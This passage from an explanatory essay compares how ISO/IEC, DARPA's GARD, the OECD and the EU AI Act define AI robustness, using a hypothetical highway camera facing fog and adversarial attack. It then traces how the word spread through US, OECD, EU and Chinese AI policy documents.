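The ISO/IEC draft gives the most exact procedure. The developer names a disturbance, sets before the test the largest acceptable drop in performance, and justifies the choice in writing. The system counts as robust to that disturbance if the measured drop is smaller than this limit. The fog lowers performance by 7 points, and the attack lowers it by 83.

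The draft doesn't specify the 10-point limit, and with a limit of 5 the system would have failed in fog as well. The seven-point drop in fog more than doubles the errors, from 5 in every hundred pictures to 12. ISO/IEC also lets developers achieve robustness by organizational means, so a system that could reliably detect fog and call a human operator might pass with a lower score. This approach is less promising against an attacker because adversarial examples are hard to detect.

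GARD's standard is the clearest to apply because DARPA published numbers. If the model gets 12 percent of attacked pictures right with a defense and none without one, the defense has restored 12 of the 95 percentage points lost to the attack. That gives a Defense Figure of Merit of 0.13, but the first phase required more than 0.3. The score would be lower if the undefended model got any attacked pictures right. The model's performance in fog would not affect the score.

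Under the OECD principle, whether a system is robust depends on the consequences of failure. Systems must "function appropriately" in adverse conditions without posing unreasonable risks, and people must be able to override or repair a system that threatens to cause undue harm. Missing an obstacle on a highway is serious, but the same error rates might be acceptable in an app that sorts holiday photographs, where an attacker would gain little and nobody would get hurt.

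The AI Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, so the answer about fog could change if competing systems reached, say, 94 percent. The answer about robustness could also change if a court relied on the recital that treats resistance to attack as part of "technical robustness". Whether or not the court did so, the company would have trouble complying with Article 15 unless it could show that 12 percent was an appropriate level of protection for this use.

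### How researchers would define it

The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023) tried to find one definition of robustness that fits all the ways machine learning researchers use the word. They define it as the relative stability of a *target* when someone or something intervenes on a *modifier*. For the highway system, the target is the accuracy of its answers and the modifier is the picture. In other research, the target might be the explanation a system gives for its answer.

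Their definition is neutral in the dispute over attacks, since fog and an attacker both alter the picture. But it conflicts with NIST's framework, which uses "robustness or generalizability" as two names for one thing. Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness is distinct from generalization. For example, a classifier that answers "lane clear" to every picture is perfectly stable in fog and under attack, but it has learned nothing it could apply to new pictures. Stability is useful only if the system performs well to begin with, which is why the ISO/IEC draft measures a drop from an established level of performance.

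*Lost in Vagueness* builds on this account and reduces it to two questions for regulators: robustness *of what*, and robustness *to what*? The paper points out that the "of what" can be the rate of one kind of error rather than overall accuracy. A filter that selects videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it blocks many good ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept some false alarms. In both cases, overall accuracy could stay the same while the error that matters became more common.

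The disturbances a system must withstand also depend on its use. A self-driving car needs protection from adversarial attacks, but an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus will spread may not. The paper therefore proposes general standards for shared terms and separate standards for each field that name the relevant disturbances and tests. The highway company would then have a list to work from, and a regulator could more easily notice omissions and ask, for example, why a standard for roadside cameras included fog but not attacks.

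*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that using accuracy to judge how a model handles changed data has no theoretical justification, and proposes a different measure based on a theory of model validation. Official documents and the tests they draw on still rely mostly on accuracy and similar scores, which are easier to explain to a buyer.

A better definition would not make robust systems easier to build. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) looks for limits that apply to any reasonable, precise notion of robustness. Hornischer reasons that trustworthiness plausibly implies robustness. If so, a limit on how robust AI can be also limits how far anyone can trust it, and a government can't remove that limit by classifying attacks as something other than a robustness problem.

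## Why did robustness become a standard part of trustworthy-AI policy?

Engineers had used the word "robustness" for decades before anyone fooled a neural network with an adversarial example. The word entered AI policy mostly through work on technical standards, and it spread quickly because the groups drafting AI principles shared members and borrowed each other's wording. Adversarial examples gave officials a striking reason to care about robustness, but they don't explain why drafters chose that word, since some official texts discuss attacks without using it and others use it without mentioning attacks. The drafters left little record of their reasons, so the evidence consists mainly of dates, wording and membership lists.

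### How the word spread

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2019), on February 11, 2019, five days after DARPA announced GARD. The order launched a government-wide effort to promote American AI and gave NIST 180 days to plan how federal agencies would take part in writing technical standards.

On May 22, 2019, the OECD adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first AI principles that governments had agreed on together. All 36 member countries signed, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). An OECD recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force. In June the leaders of the G20, which also includes China, Russia and India,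 welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's text.

China also used the word "robust" in its documents. A government committee called for more robust AI in principles published in June 2019. In September 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies AI risks and matches them with countermeasures.

In December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (Trump administration, 2020), which set nine principles for civilian agencies. Four weeks later the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 became law. It required NIST to write its risk management framework and, according to the U.S. Code, to define 12 "aspects of trustworthiness".

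| Document | Date | Wording | Where attacks appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 | February 2019 | "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems" | In a separate section |
| OECD and G20 principles | May and June 2019 | "Robustness, security and safety" | Not named, though "misuse" is |
| Executive Order 13960 | December 2020 | "Safe, secure, and resilient" | "adversarial manipulation", in the same principle |
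| Defense act for fiscal 2021 | January 2021 | "robustness", one of 12 aspects | Under "safety and robustness" |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024 | Robustness, as a risk of models and algorithms | Partly under robustness, with a separate entry for adversarial attacks |

Executive Order 13960 is the exception because it does not contain the word "robust". It came from the same administration as the 2019 order and refers to that order twice.

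The list in the defense act looks hastily assembled. It includes both "fairness" and "bias", although a trustworthy system should be fair and avoid bias. It also includes "validation" and "verification", which are ways of checking a system rather than properties of it. Congress seems to have gathered the terms then in use and left NIST to sort them out. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added testbeds for "robust and trustworthy" AI, where NIST may study what makes systems fail or leaves them open to attack.

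In its original principles, the OECD called for AI systems to pose no "unreasonable safety risk". It extended this to security risks when it revised the principles in May 2024. By then 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed them, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

### What the surveys of principles counted

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, compared 84 guidelines. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice or fairness in 68, and "non-maleficence", or avoiding harm, in 60. The survey placed safety and security under non-maleficence and did not include robustness among its 11 principles.

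*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 report by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, examined 36 prominent documents. "Safety and security" appeared in 81 percent of them, fairness in 100 percent, and privacy in 97 percent. The report used "safety" to mean that a system works properly and avoids unintended harm, and "security" to mean protection against outside threats. It did not give robustness its own heading either.

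These counts show that most sets of AI principles call for safety or security. They don't show how many use the word "robustness", because both surveys grouped related words. Robustness is a standard term mainly in government texts and technical standards, and only 18 of the 84 documents in the 2019 survey came from government agencies. Many drafters who wanted AI to work under difficult conditions wrote "safe", "reliable" or "resilient" instead.

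### Did adversarial examples put it there?

If officials chose the word "robustness" because of adversarial examples, their documents should mention attacks near it. The 2021 defense act does so when it allows NIST to support research on "safety and robustness", including the ability of AI systems "to withstand unexpected inputs and adversarial attacks". Congress was following a concern that had been in federal documents since the 2016 strategic plan.

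The other texts fit less well. In the 2019 order, Trump asked for standards that "minimize vulnerability to attacks from malicious actors", but the word "robust" appears four sections away. The OECD's principles mention neither adversarial examples nor data poisoning. On its website, the OECD explains robustness as the ability to withstand adverse conditions, "including digital security risks". It therefore did intend to cover attacks, but as one of several adverse conditions.

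Executive Order 13960 is the strongest evidence against this explanation. It requires agencies to make their AI resilient against "adversarial manipulation" and "other malicious exploitation", so its drafters were thinking about attackers, yet they chose "resilient" rather than "robust". Ten months earlier, the Pentagon had similarly replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness" in its ethical principles, although its advisers had warned about adversarial attacks.

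The stop-sign experiment did reach the OECD. A post on its AI policy site illustrates an "AI attack" with a slightly damaged stop sign that an AI system classifies as a green light, repeating the mistake in Comiter's 2019 report. But the OECD launched the site in February 2020, about nine months after it adopted the principles, so the post is evidence of how people later explained the robustness principle, not of how it was drafted.

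The timing is also weak evidence that the stop-sign experiment caused the word "robustness" to spread. The word spread within two years of the experiment, but Jobin and colleagues found that 88 percent of the guidelines in their survey came out after 2016, so almost any word in AI policy would show the same pattern.

### An old engineering word

The statistician George Box used "robust" in 1953 for tests that still work when their assumptions are somewhat wrong. The same idea applies to averages. Suppose five sensors report temperatures of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 degrees. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 12. If the last sensor reports 1,000 instead of 14, the mean jumps to 209.2 but the median is still 12, which is why statisticians call the median robust.

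A changed reading affects a calculation in the same way whether a loose wire or a saboteur caused the change. The word "robustness" could therefore describe resistance to both faults and attacks long before AI policy existed, which may be why later documents could use it for either.

Other engineers adopted the term too. Control engineers design robust autopilots, which keep an aircraft stable even when the equations describing the aircraft are slightly wrong. By 1990 IEEE, an engineering association that writes standards, had defined robustness in its software glossary. Developers of flight software run "robustness" tests with abnormal inputs before regulators certify the software.

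If drafters inherited the word from this tradition, it should appear in passages about standards and testing, near words like "reliable" and "verification", and it should cover more than attacks. The 2019 executive order fits this pattern closely, using "robust" only once, right after "reliable", in its instruction to NIST about technical standards. The defense act groups safety and robustness with assurance, verification and validation.

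People who wrote standards also took part in the OECD's work. The OECD lists the managing director of IEEE's standards arm as a member of its expert group, and thanks Wael Diab, chairman of the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, for contributing to the subgroups. The list does not include what either of them proposed.

Japan's 2017 draft guidelines for AI developers mentioned robustness under the heading of security and explained it as tolerance of physical attacks and accidents. Osamu Sudoh and Susumu Hirano, two professors who had worked on those guidelines, later joined the OECD's expert group.

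This explanation overlaps with the one about adversarial examples, because researchers who study attacks took the word "robustness" from the same engineering tradition. Mądry and colleagues based their formula on *robust optimization*, a branch of mathematics in which a planner chooses the option with the best worst case. An official who learned the word from their paper would have borrowed it indirectly from engineering.

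But the engineering tradition doesn't fully explain why "robustness" appears on so many lists. "Reliability" and "resilience" have an equally long history in engineering, and Executive Order 13960 uses "reliable" and "resilient" instead.

### What AI safety researchers contributed

AI safety researchers study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including systems much more capable than people. Some of them promoted the word early. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it. The research agenda that came with the letter, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, divided robustness into four parts:

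- **Verification:** did the developers build the system correctly?
- **Validity:** does a correctly built system have unwanted effects?
- **Security:** can outsiders manipulate it?
- **Control:** can people correct it once it is running?

Robustness in this policy sense was much broader than resistance to adversarial examples. It also included human control, so a system that worked perfectly in fog and under attack would still fall short if nobody could turn it off.

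*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, followed in June 2016. One of the five research problems it described was "robustness to distributional shift", which means coping with data unlike the training data. For example, a cleaning robot that learned its habits in an office might behave dangerously on a factory floor. The paper listed malicious attackers separately, as a security question. NIST's framework and the EU AI Act later made a similar distinction.

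In September 2018, researchers at DeepMind sorted their safety work into specification, robustness and assurance. They counted adversarial inputs under robustness, so the word did not have a settled meaning even within this small field.

Several people from this community were in a position to bring the word "robustness" into policy. The OECD's expert group included Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, who co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and Verity Harding of DeepMind. The EU's expert group included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Francesca Rossi of IBM, who had signed the 2015 letter. Their membership doesn't prove that they influenced the policies, and both groups had more than 50 members.

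The best textual evidence that the 2015 agenda influenced policy is in the defense act. Under "safety and robustness", Congress listed "assurance, verification, validation, security, control" and the ability to withstand attacks. Four of those words match the agenda's four parts of robustness in the same order, except that the agenda has "validity" instead of "validation". Verification and validation are often paired in engineering, so that half of the match is weak evidence. Listing security and control next, under the same heading, is more unusual. The drafters may have used the agenda or a later text based on it, but nobody has shown that they did.

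Safety groups do not appear to have campaigned for the word "robustness". In September 2020 the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Russell's research center at Berkeley sent the National Security Commission on AI their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*. Their own phrase was "safe, reliable, and ethical". They mentioned AI's susceptibility to adversarial attacks in one sentence, and applied "robustness" to AI while quoting the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board. The choice of word evidently mattered less to them than getting the military to reward red teaming, write safety standards into its contracts and put safety before speed.

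The researchers may have had more effect on what "robustness" came to cover. In 2023 Russell and Rossi became two of the three co-chairs of an OECD group on the long-term future of AI, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023). The following year the OECD added to its robustness principle that people must be able to override or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. This addition closely resembles "control" in the 2015 agenda. But the OECD attributes its revisions to a review of how countries had applied the principles and doesn't credit the group. The group also couldn't have influenced the OECD's choice of the word in 2019, because it didn't meet until 2023.

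### A word that offends nobody

The term "robustness" may have caught on partly because it sounds like a technical matter that engineers can presumably measure, whereas people disagree about what "fairness" means, and for whom. If so, "robustness" should appear in the policy documents of rival governments and survive changes of power better than more political terms.

Administrations of both US parties have used the term "robustness" in AI policy. Trump used it in 2019, and Congress put it into law in 2021, in a defense act that both parties passed over his veto. NIST kept the term in the framework it published under President Biden. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for research on "adversarial robustness", while asking NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the same framework. Russian officials sat in the OECD's expert group, and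 China's own framework also uses the word.

In April 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would write NIST's AI center into law by adding a section to the 2021 act. The center would study the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI. This list keeps robustness from the 2021 list but omits fairness, bias, ethics and privacy. Lieu and Obernolte didn't reject those goals, since the bill would leave the old list in force, but they did keep them out of the center's mission.

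Businesses had little reason to object, because promising to make products that keep working is easier for a company than promising to stop selling them to certain customers. The USCIB, which represents American companies at the OECD, wrote in 2019 that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the recommendation. A lobby group has an interest in advertising its influence, but the companies were certainly involved, since IBM and Microsoft appear on the membership list.

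Political convenience better explains why the word "robustness" lasted than why anyone chose it, since "safety" and "reliability" are just as hard to oppose. Uncontroversial words are also easy to leave out, and the Pentagon and Executive Order 13960 both omitted "robustness," apparently without dispute.

Robustness is also less measurable than it seems. None of the 2019 policy texts contains a number or a test. DARPA's GARD program had both, but even a perfect defense could not always have met DARPA's goals.

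### Shared drafters and copied text

Robustness spread partly because policymakers copied earlier documents. The G20 took its principles from the OECD and acknowledged doing so. The 2026 bill repeats, almost word for word, the 2021 act's phrase about withstanding "unexpected inputs and adversarial attacks."

In other cases the link is the people involved. The OECD's expert group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the OECD membership list shows connections to several other bodies:

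| Member | Other role |
|---|---|
| Irina Orssich and Jean-Yves Roger | Officials at the European Commission, which had its own expert group writing guidelines at the time |
| Robert Kroplewski | Poland's representative, and a member of the Commission's expert group |
| Jim Kurose | Assistant director for AI at the White House science office |
| Urs Gasser and Ryan Budish | Researchers at the Berkman Klein Center, which published the 2020 survey of principles |

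Kurose also headed the part of the National Science Foundation where Lynne Parker worked when she co-led the 2016 strategic plan. Two of the center's staff had helped prepare one of the documents counted in the 2020 survey, so the survey was not an entirely outside view of the principles.

The dates rule out some borrowing but not all of it. The EU's expert group already had "robustness" as a requirement in its draft of December 2018. Trump's order came in February 2019, an OECD committee approved the draft recommendation in mid-March, and the EU group finished its guidelines in April. The OECD can't have copied the final European guidelines, but it could have used the December draft. The White House could have picked up the word from either body through its officials, or from neither. Because the three groups worked at the same time and shared some advisers, they would probably have arrived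 at similar lists even without conscious copying.

The surviving records don't show why robustness became a standard part of trustworthy-AI policy. The OECD's summary of its expert group's deliberations covers a common understanding of what an AI system is and a description of the stages of its life cycle, but it does not mention robustness. A serious argument over the word would probably have left some trace in the summary, so the omission suggests that the experts regarded the word as ordinary.

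The term "robustness" most likely came from the engineering tradition. Once it was in a few influential texts, later drafters had a practical reason to keep it, since a new term would have raised doubts about whether they meant something different. Copying was not automatic, though, as Executive Order 13960 shows.

### Agreement without commitment

Critics argue that broad words like "robustness" succeed because they commit nobody to anything. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group, made this complaint in a newspaper article in April 2019, on the day the group presented its guidelines. He called the guidelines "deliberately vague" and described "trustworthy AI" as a marketing story invented by industry. The same year, Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* that agreement on high-level principles can hide deep political disagreement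 about what they require. Jobin and colleagues found evidence of this in their survey, where authors who used the same principle often disagreed about what it meant and how to apply it.

The OECD's robustness principle is open to criticism because governments that signed it promised to "promote and implement" it but did not have to pass a law, run a test or meet a deadline. The main check is a report to the OECD's governing council. In the first report, after five years, the OECD concluded that the signatories were implementing the recommendation that contains the principle. The next is due by 2029, and later reports can be up to ten years apart. A country could sign in good faith without ever finding out whether any AI system on its territory withstands an attack.

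Defenders of the principles can reply that shared words had to come before shared standards. The OECD wanted its text to be "implementable and flexible enough to stand the test of time", and the robustness principle needed only modest changes five years later. In the United States, the 2019 order put NIST to work on standards for robust AI. Two years later Congress told NIST to establish "common definitions" for the aspects of trustworthiness and to align its framework with international standards. It authorized about $391 million over five years for all of NIST's work on AI standards, though the money still had to be appropriated. Each step produced something more exact than the one before, ending with NIST's adoption of ISO/IEC's definition of robustness.

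Congress's instruction also supports the critics, since it would have been unnecessary if people already agreed on what the terms meant. The chain of documents has also not yet produced a fixed standard that a system can fail. ISO/IEC's draft gives a procedure for testing robustness but lets the developer set the threshold. The European draft standard that covers adversarial examples in detail is about cybersecurity, because the AI Act had moved attacks from robustness to cybersecurity.

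DARPA had numerical targets for GARD in February 2019, three months before the OECD adopted its robustness principle and without any international agreement on definitions. It was funding the work and needed a way to judge the results. The governments that signed the OECD principles also buy large amounts of AI, and they could require a minimum score under adversarial attack in their own contracts without waiting for a common definition.
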